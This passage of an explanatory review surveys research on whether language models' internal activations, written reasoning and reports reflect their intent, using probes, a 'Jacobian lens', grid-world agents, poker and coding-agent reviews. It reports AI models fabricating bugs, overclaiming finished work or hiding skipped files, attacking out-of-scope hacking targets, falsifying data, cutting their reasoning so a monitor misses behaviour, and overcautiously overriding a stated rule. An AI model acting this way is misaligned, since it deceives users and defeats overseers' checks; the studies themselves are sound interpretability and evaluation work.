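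The models in these tests always wrote the most probable token, so each prompt had only one possible reply. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to a price of 225 in one run and 230 in the next. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in both runs, so they can at most indicate how likely each price is. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict the whole distribution of likely replies.

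### Choosing a rhyme a line ahead

Couplets make a cleaner test because the second line has to rhyme with the first. *What's the plan?* builds on an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In that study, after a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" in its activations at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit".

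They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time. After one line about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night." With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They found patterns for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

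*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. Ma and Rui are more sceptical in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Using probes, they could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, more clearly in larger models. They then used *activation patching*, which replaces some activations with those from another text, and found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also finds that models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

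Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Steering can push a model much harder than its own activations would, so it can show that a pattern is capable of changing the rhyme without showing that the model normally depends on that pattern.

### The words a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get round a probe's dependence on its training labels by calculating which words a given pattern of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. They call their tool the *Jacobian lens*. It starts from the activations h at one layer and position, and measures how a small change there would alter the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. Averaging this over a thousand texts gives a matrix J for each layer:

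J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for positions t′ ≥ t
word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The output is a ranked list of words. The researchers use an average because a pattern might lead to a word in one text by coincidence, and they want patterns that make a word available in general.

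The lens also gives each word a direction in the activations. To test whether a word on the list has any effect, Gurnee and colleagues swap its direction for another word's and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. These are some of their results, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Word in the lens | Replacement | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | soccer | rugby | "Soccer" becomes "Rugby" |
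| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | "8" becomes "6" |
| Finish a couplet after "The soldier marched into the night" | fight | light | "coming fight" becomes "morning light" |
| Choose A or B again after a good outcome | repeat | switch | "A" becomes "B" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
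| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish | French | none, the text stays in Spanish |

The couplet passes the stricter test because the swap also changed "coming" to "morning", a word that comes before the rhyme. The choice between A and B is closest to what an agent does. The model saw a series of its past choices and read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Before it answered, the lens showed "repeat" if the outcome had made it happy and "switch" if it had made it sad. Exchanging the two groups of words reversed the choice in both directions.

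Swaps don't always work. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, like the spider question, they produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers by another route or whether its patterns for numbers don't match the lens. Either would be a problem for anyone trying to read a selling agent's price. The basic lens also finds only single tokens, so it might list "Friday" but not "the offer lapses on Friday unless you've paid".

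The lens readings for the Spanish passage included "Spanish" both when the model answered questions about the passage and when it continued the passage. Across eight such passages, swapping the language changed nearly every answer about the language but left the continuations largely unchanged. The model evidently has another way to keep writing in Spanish. Its reports about its own behaviour may therefore depend on different activations from the ones that produce the behaviour.

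Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns that the lens picks out to a *global workspace*. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain has many specialized processes and a small shared store that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a plan about where to go shopping as an example of what the store holds. People can describe and reason about such a plan, unlike the adjustments that keep them upright. In the models, about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers split the pattern for a concept into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. Despite their small share of the variation, swapping the lens parts put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

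The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, while Anthropic was still revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. The commentary is therefore not an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, and notes that the results don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

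The lens sometimes shows an intention before the text does. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and claim to have discovered it. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote "add", before its text contained any word about deception.

But a word in the lens doesn't always represent an intent. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in earlier training. They asked it for a function to check credit-card numbers, with no test it could cheat on, and forced its answer to begin with "I". At that token the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words may reveal a general disposition, which is useful to an auditor, but they don't show that the model had decided to deceive anyone in that reply.

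### When an agent settles on a move

Agents that write out their reasoning can write thousands of tokens about one decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked such decisions in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Their agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it sees the current map and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. It writes its reasoning and then outputs a move (left, right, up or down).

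The researchers cut each finished piece of reasoning at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart. At every cut they added a fixed ending that forces an answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They define the *commitment point* as the earliest cut after which the most probable move never changes again:

commitment point = smallest k such that top move(k′) = top move(k) for every k′ ≥ k

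Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The top move changed an average of six times before then. The mean probability of the move the agent finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

In 753 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues also found a written commitment, which they define as a concluding sentence that names the final move and is not contradicted by a later one. The forced answers had settled before this sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens. The researchers note that two other 2026 papers, *Reasoning Theater* and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also find that reasoning models can settle on an answer well before they stop writing.

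The agent usually settled on a move while it was already writing about its options. Only 37.0% of decisions reached their commitment point before the reasoning first mentioned any move as a candidate, and that first mention typically came 30% of the way through the reasoning. The written commitment comes late partly because it is defined as a conclusion that the agent never follows with another option.

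### Whether a forced answer creates the preference

When forced to answer, an agent always favors some move, even if it has no settled preference. With no reasoning at all, the model already gave the eventual move an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for an even split. Much of this difference came from a tendency to go right. The eventual move started at 0.66 when it was right, but at only 0.14 when it was up or down. Decisions to go right also had the earliest commitment points, 0.39 of the way through the reasoning, compared with 0.61 for decisions to go down. Some early commitments may therefore be defaults that the reasoning never overturned.

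The method doesn't disturb the decision it measures, because the researchers add the forced ending to reasoning the agent has already finished. At the last cut, the forced answer matched the agent's real move every time. At earlier cuts, the forced answer shows what the agent would do if it had to stop there. A laptop seller interrupted mid-thought could name a price, but might have named a different one a minute later. Even at cuts where the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the top move had an 8.9% chance of changing again.

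A model's behavior seems to be connected to what it would say if interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest, principled reflections when someone paused its work and asked for them. They tested it without interruptions by asking it to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. The score rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for ethics-related words that the training had made more active. This supports a general link, but it can't show that any particular answer the model gives when interrupted is what it had in mind.

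### Why readable information need not control behaviour

A probe can find information in the activations simply because the model has read it. If the owner's instructions mention a Friday deadline, the activations will probably contain "Friday" whether or not the reply uses it.

In three of the decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the grid-world agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model in a separate run whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. The question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered while choosing its move, but the agent still had everything it needed to avoid the wall.

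To measure such failures across all decisions, Okcu and colleagues define a *belief–action gap*. They first use probes to estimate where the agent takes itself to be and whether it has the key. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, estimates how much it values each situation that a move could lead to. For a chosen move a, the gap is

R = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of a)

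where both averages run over the situations that the probes consider possible. In an invented example from the paper, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. An agent that knew its exact situation could expect 5.34. The remaining 1.39 is the value of that knowledge, and it measures uncertainty, not a failure to act on what the agent had.

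| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty in the probes' estimate | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its estimated preferences, even though the probes became less accurate at identifying its situation. For situations that weren't in their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it.

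However, the value estimates are weak. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25% right. The researchers also fitted the estimates separately for the two conditions, so a change in the scale of the values could explain some of the drop in the gap.

Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its surroundings at successive points in its reasoning, and found that its preferred move usually changed without any visible change in its grasp of the facts. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

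The researchers then tried to control the choice by editing activations. They edited the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer, where a program could predict how decided the model was with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of the same size did so just as often. Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

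The model may still use these activations. The program predicted how decided the model was, but the edits were meant to change which move it chose, and the two could depend on different patterns. Attention also lets the model draw on all the earlier reasoning, which the edits left unchanged. Okcu and colleagues had no direction already known to steer this model, so they can't rule out that they edited the wrong layers or used the wrong kind of edit. Gurnee and colleagues did change choices with their swaps, but they used a different model, chose directions for their average effect on its words, and applied them at every position.

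Probes that check an agent's messages have the same limitation: the information they can read may not be information the model uses (see "How to measure whether the words carry the intent").

### When the words come first

Editing the text of the reasoning had a much larger effect. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They did this 396 times, using the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning. When forced to answer, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the map's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning restored the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

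A single added sentence could be enough to change the agent's answer. The researchers cut off its reasoning at various points and added a remark that it should double-check, followed by a claim that the second most probable move was correct. They then forced it to answer.

| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Forced answers that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
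| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the top move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the suggestion itself. The drop in the last row is partly due to timing, because the model tends to be more confident later in its reasoning, and controlling for position removes much of the link between confidence and resistance. The model also had to answer immediately after the sentence. An agent that could continue reasoning might look at the map again and reject the suggestion, but the experiment didn't test that.

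In normal use nobody inserts such sentences, but the model's own words can have a similar effect. Suppose the laptop seller that favored 225 over 230, by 55% to 40%, happens to write "230". It is now continuing a message that offers 230, and it may add that this is a fair price for a laptop with a new screen. A reader would take that for the reason behind the choice, but before writing the number the agent had only leaned towards 225. It may well stick to 230 afterwards, an intent it formed only after writing the number.

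Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence of this effect. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of a reply that chose the other option and let the model continue. Right after the unwanted choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that choice, and in 11% it ended its reply there. In the one remaining case, it backtracked and said it had no preferences.

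The result was very different when the researchers began the reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person it was about. The model then corrected itself or stopped nearly every time, and argued for the mistake in only 3% of cases. A price in a negotiation is more like a preference than a capital city, because usually no fact makes 225 right and 230 wrong. An agent is therefore probably less likely to correct an accidental price than an accidental falsehood, unless its instructions fix the price. However, the experiment forced the model into choices it had clearly rejected, which normal sampling would seldom do. Sampling accidents are more likely between options that were already close, where less intent is lost.

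Asking a model afterwards whether it meant what it wrote doesn't settle the matter, because models don't have full access to their own plans. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their replies in advance, the estimates were much less accurate than the probes' predictions from the same models' activations.

In some conditions, a model can report a pattern that researchers have put into its activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in it. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations while it read the user's message, then wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought. In most trials, the model went on to name the right word without having mentioned it earlier in the reply. The reports relied on a small group of attention components that carry such patterns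 from one position to another. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these components, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

The same experiment shows why a confident answer isn't enough evidence. When the researchers began the reply with the same claim but had implanted nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the answer reflected something in its activations, even though the researchers hadn't put it there. A seller that wrote 230 by chance might similarly write that it meant to, and support this with something that really was in its activations, such as the 40% probability it had given to 230. To find out which number was most likely before the seller wrote one, an investigator would have to save the activations, or at least the token probabilities, from that moment.

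## From written reasoning to the final message and the action

Many agents write out their reasoning, state a decision, act on it and tell someone what they did. The laptop seller might reason that the buyer is keen and the owner wants at least 210, conclude that it should ask for 225, send the offer, and report to the owner that it has told the buyer about the Friday deadline. Each step can fail even when the others succeed. The conclusion may not follow from the reasoning, the offer may differ from the conclusion, and the report may describe a message that the agent never sent. The owner is least likely to notice a false report, because they read the report instead of the chat.

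### Poker with a stated decision

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested the steps from reasoning to conclusion and from conclusion to action in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for every decision. The calculation uses two numbers. A hand's *equity* is its estimated chance of winning. The *pot odds* are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot plus that cost. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, and a player who wins more often than one time in six gains on average by calling. Wang's prompts give this rule, and the reference program uses nearly the same one, with equity estimated from 500 simulated deals:

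fold if equity < pot odds
raise if equity > pot odds + 0.05
otherwise call

One prompt told the agent to think step by step, write its decision on a line beginning "DECISION:", and then give its move in a fixed format for the simulator to execute. Wang compared the decision line with the move. He also tried a cruder method, in which he ignored the line, searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", and took the last match as the decision.

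| Model | Mismatch, labelled line | Answers it could read | Mismatch, phrase search | Answers it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 95% | 26.4% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 100% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 62% | too few to count | 0.7% |

The phrase search can record false contradictions because agents also write about moves they don't choose. Suppose an agent writes "I should raise. With a weaker hand it would be best to call", and then raises. The search uses the last matching phrase, "best to call", and records a contradiction. The program that checked promises in Diplomacy made a similar mistake when it counted a conditional retreat as a promise. The search also had very little text to search for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which keeps its reasoning in a separate field.

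Judging by the paper's error ranges, Haiku's 0.7% and DeepSeek's figure both come from a separate and larger run with a different prompt, which makes the table's comparison less direct. Flash-Lite's two rates are consistent with a single set of 441 decisions, so its drop from 22.0% to 1.8% is the best evidence that the parser caused most of the apparent contradictions. Wang limits the claim to this simple kind of search and doesn't extend it to other published rates. He advises making agents state their decisions in a form that a program can read.

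Low mismatch rates are also to be expected here, because the decision line is in the model's context when it writes its move, and the model has usually passed its commitment point well before writing either. The result shows that agents carry out a decision they just wrote down. It is weak evidence about whether they keep promises to other people as later events unfold, like the promises language models often broke in Diplomacy.

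### A rule stated and then overridden

To test the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had Haiku play 150 more hands with a prompt that required four labelled lines: its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In one logged example, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, wrote out the rule and decided to call. But

0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, and 0.42 > 0.217

so the rule says to raise. The agent had noticed that 42% was well above the 16.7% it needed. It explained that a raise wasn't justified because of "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents", which the rule doesn't take into account.

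Haiku's moves matched the reference program's in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang could interpret 653 of the mismatches. In 37.8% of these, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15, and another 28.8% were close to a threshold. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), Haiku's numbers were reasonable, but its decision didn't follow from them under the rule. All but one of those 218 decisions were more cautious than the rule. Equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so they were rarely near misses.

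Wang argues that the pattern points to a habit of hedging, because an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions. The 99.5% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When the rule requires a raise, any mistake has to be on the cautious side, because raising is the boldest move available. When staying in is free, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 5%, so it may have required one most of the time.

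A second experiment gives better support. Wang told some of the Haiku agents to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference program rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could therefore follow the rule in many cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the first run. Most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came from poor estimates of equity or from close decisions.

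It is a stretch to describe this as the agent's own rule, because the prompt dictated its wording. Haiku may have decided to call for the reason it gave afterwards, and copied the rule out without reasoning from it. The reason also made sense as poker strategy. Comparing equity with pot odds shows whether calling is better than folding, but not whether raising is better than calling. Wang replies that a decision that departs from the stated rule is a mismatch, however good the rule is. That is true, but the one-third share includes only moves that differed from the reference program's, so the share does depend on the rule.

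Either way, the failure matters to an operator who needs a rule followed. An owner might tell the selling agent to accept any bid above 210, only for it to repeat the instruction and then decline 215 because the buyer seems unreliable. Putting the rule in the prompt isn't a reliable fix. Haiku agents that received the rule but wrote no reasoning matched the reference program in 54.6% of decisions, while those that reasoned step by step without the rule matched it in 61.0%.

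The study has a single author, covers one game without any conversation, and uses small or older models. But a much stronger model has shown a related pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra worked on simulated hacking exercises. In a group of runs selected as likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were in scope, yet it often attacked others. A more explicit instruction helped here too. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

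### Promises made before the case is known

In the poker study, the decision and the move were moments apart. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts more between the words and the choice. It examines whether an agent behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its role description, memories and rules.

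Each agent first said how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. It then received a multiple-choice case from one of 12 regulated fields, often with added pressure such as urgency or a manager's demand. Finally, a follow-up message challenged its answer. A separate language model rated the original commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent's final choice complied with the policy.

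Every agent's commitment scored 4 or 5 in every run. With the role description and memories in place, these are the shares of runs in which the final choice broke the policy:

| Model | Average commitment (1–5) | Broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% |

Kang and colleagues call this the *say-do gap*. They point out that here it equals the violation rate, because every run began with a strong commitment. If an agent makes the same promise whatever it is going to do, listeners can't use the promise to predict its behavior. When the researchers removed Gemma's role description and memories, its violations rose to about 9%, but its promises were still rated strong in every run. An operator who only asked the agent about its principles would have missed the change.

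A more specific question might have revealed more, because the agents promised in general terms before they saw the case. A violation could therefore mean that the promise was empty, that the agent didn't recognize the case as one its promise covered, or that the challenge changed its choice. All three count as broken commitments. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record the agent's choice before the challenge and ask for its commitment again once it knew the details. The violation rates also come from only 96 test items, each run five times, with one basic scenario for each field.

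### One estimate behind statements and choices

Both studies compare a statement with the choice that follows it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a model's statements and choices reflect the same underlying estimate. If the laptop agent says that a buyer will probably accept 225, it should tend to hold out for 225 and to take a bet that the buyer will pay it.

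They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions. Three were about the probability, and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could account for all 16 answers. For each decision j, their model is

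log-odds(model says yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · log-odds(z)

where the log-odds of p is log[p/(1 − p)] and βⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The two constants set how high z must be before the model tends to say yes, and how sharply it switches.

If one number is enough, z estimated from either the probability answers or the decisions should predict the other. For the most capable models, predictions in both directions ranked pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together.

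Weaker models were less predictable and reacted to how the researchers framed the question. In one version, the researchers told the model to act if the probability was above a third. In another, they said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. All three lead to the same decision for someone who cares only about the average result, because the bet breaks even at a probability of a third (2 · ⅓ − 1 · ⅔ = 0). But weaker models often needed a higher z before they would take the bet, while the strongest models mostly treated the three versions alike.

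The study shows that an observer can predict a capable model's choices from its statements, but not that the statements cause the choices. The model answered each question separately, and some of the agreement between statements and choices must come from the case itself. Given an alarming medical file, a model is likely to report a high risk in one run and order the test in another.

Smolin and Wilder addressed part of this. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times and asked questions after each round. About half of the variation in stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model was continuing from. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. So if the laptop's owner opens a new conversation and asks the agent how likely the buyer was to accept 225, the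 answer may differ from the estimate behind the original offer. The cases were also single decisions, with no promises to keep and no one the model had reason to mislead.

### Reports on finished work

Coding agents provide the best evidence on whether agents report their actions accurately, because their logs record each file they open and each command they run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines *overclaiming* as a final response that reports work the agent's log shows it didn't do. The researchers asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to explain what their review had covered. All the files would fit in each model's context, and there were no broken tools or hidden files.

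The test for skipping a file was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agent still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of missed files. These figures cover four of the 12 models and are percentages of each model's runs.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
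|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed it had read everything or because it didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it, while Grok-4.6 failed to mention it in more than half of its runs. A check that looked only for false statements would miss these omissions and rank Grok as the most honest of these four models.

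The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

Splitting the work among more agents didn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to subagents, more runs covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation also adds another place where a report can go wrong. They quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

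These rates don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers used only five kinds of review, and made them large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have affected Opus's results. Their definition of the behaviour deliberately leaves out intent, so it covers an agent that lost track of which files it had opened as well as one that knew it had skipped some.

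*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. In the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, 68.8% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

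To see what kinds of claims these were, Yang and colleagues categorized a different set of 339 that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some belong to more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% | The agent said a filter handled a case that it skipped |
| Misreported an observation | 13.3% | The agent added four tasks to a list of six and reported 14 |
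| Gave a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as established |
| Credited work to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent said a live website was running a fix when it still ran the old version |

These shares cover mistakes that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than the figures show. In many of the cases the agent had done real work. One agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user never got the change they wanted. The log showed both the tests and the upload, so a reviewer who checked only that they had happened would have accepted the report.

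Correcting such a report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. If nobody questions a report, there is no correction to measure. According to Smyth and colleagues, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems in 20,574 coding sessions, but that study includes only problems that developers visibly corrected. The 22.58% is a share of problems, Yang's 37.24% is a share of reports, and Smyth's 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews, so the figures can't be used to rank agents or show a trend.

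Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI measures how often a model's final response in coding tasks misrepresents its work, including false claims about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work still under way. On tasks chosen to provoke misrepresentation, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour.

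OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. Its monitor found low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. This category includes overclaiming but also other behaviour, so neither figure is a rate of false reports. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also found that Astra sometimes repeated its false claims when a person asked about them. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test.

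Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause much of the overclaiming. If the grader can't see what an agent did, a convincing claim of success may earn more reward than an honest account of unfinished work. An agent might also learn to claim success on easy tasks that it always finishes, then keep doing so on harder ones. Their experiment can't test either explanation. But in an account they cite, OpenAI says an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

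### What the reasoning leaves out

An agent's written reasoning may not mention why it gave a false report. In a 2023 study that Wang cites, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations. More recently, OpenAI reported that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaves, its reasoning is less likely to reveal it than earlier models' reasoning was. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, and the monitor then sometimes missed what it was doing. Astra can also do many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning, so some of its decisions may leave no text to inspect. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which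 it was told to try. Even so, the owner can't conclude that the laptop agent omitted the Friday deadline by accident just because its reasoning doesn't mention withholding it.

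## How confidence and commitment change in the wording

An agent can get every fact right and still misstate its intent, because a sentence also conveys how sure the speaker is and how firmly they have decided. Suppose the laptop's buyer asks when the owner last replaced the battery. The agent leans towards 2023 but isn't sure, and it writes, "He replaced it in 2023." That is the year the agent had in mind, but the wording leaves out its doubt. The counter-offer had the opposite problem, because "I could do 225" made a final price sound negotiable.

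The battery answer sounds more certain than the agent is, and the counter-offer sounds less firm than it is. In both cases the decision is intact and only the wording has changed, whereas Haiku's overcautious poker moves were poor decisions.

### Estimating how sure a model is

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sample 20 further answers and count how many contradict the original:

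confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers) / 20

If 12 of the agent's 20 further answers also give 2023 as the year for the battery, its confidence in that year is 0.6. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it measures only consistency, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in all 20 answers.

Researchers with more access can use token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probability that the model gives to each letter. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true and read off the probability of "true". A method called DeepConf looks at the k most probable tokens at each point in the text:

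C = −(average of log P over those k tokens)

When the model strongly expects one token, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so C is high.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, use a third method, which weights the token probabilities in each step of a model's reasoning according to the model's activations. It then combines the result with the model's confidence in earlier steps, because doubt about an early step should carry over to later ones.

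These methods can give different results for the same text. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.82 by the activation method, 0.70 by repeated sampling and 0.61 by DeepConf. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness, which is much too cautious compared with the first figure and about right compared with the last. It answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so it was overconfident by all three methods. The DeepConf figure also depends on an arbitrary choice, since Gani and colleagues divide C by 8 and cap it at 1 to fit the scale.

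### Scoring the words against the confidence

Yona and colleagues define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to its being true, judging only by the answer. They use a language model in place of the reader, and check its scores against a survey in which people assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely".

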